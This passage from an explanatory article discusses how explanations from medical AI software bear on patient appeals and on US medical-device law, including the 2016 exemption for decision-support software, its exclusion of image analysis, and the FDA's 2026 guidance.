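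The same distinction applies in a hospital. If a faithful list of the program's inputs includes a test the patient never had, she can point out the mistake, but a correct list would not show that the diagnosis was right. The text that misled lay people about moles would be an even worse basis for an appeal, because it may not reflect anything the network used.

### American rules for medical software

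Under American medical device law, by contrast, whether a regulator examines a program at all can depend partly on explanations. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. A program that matches a patient's recorded diagnosis to published treatment guidelines and shows her the relevant passages might qualify.

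The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but it can't remove this exclusion, which is in the statute. A program that finds pneumonia on an X-ray is therefore a medical device, however clearly it shows the basis for its results. Its manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it, but usually doesn't have to run a trial.

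The exemption from FDA review is reasonable when a doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline she knows. It is riskier when the basis given for the recommendation is a persuasive paragraph, because she may read the reasons and not notice when they are wrong. For images, at least, a manufacturer can't avoid review by adding a heatmap.
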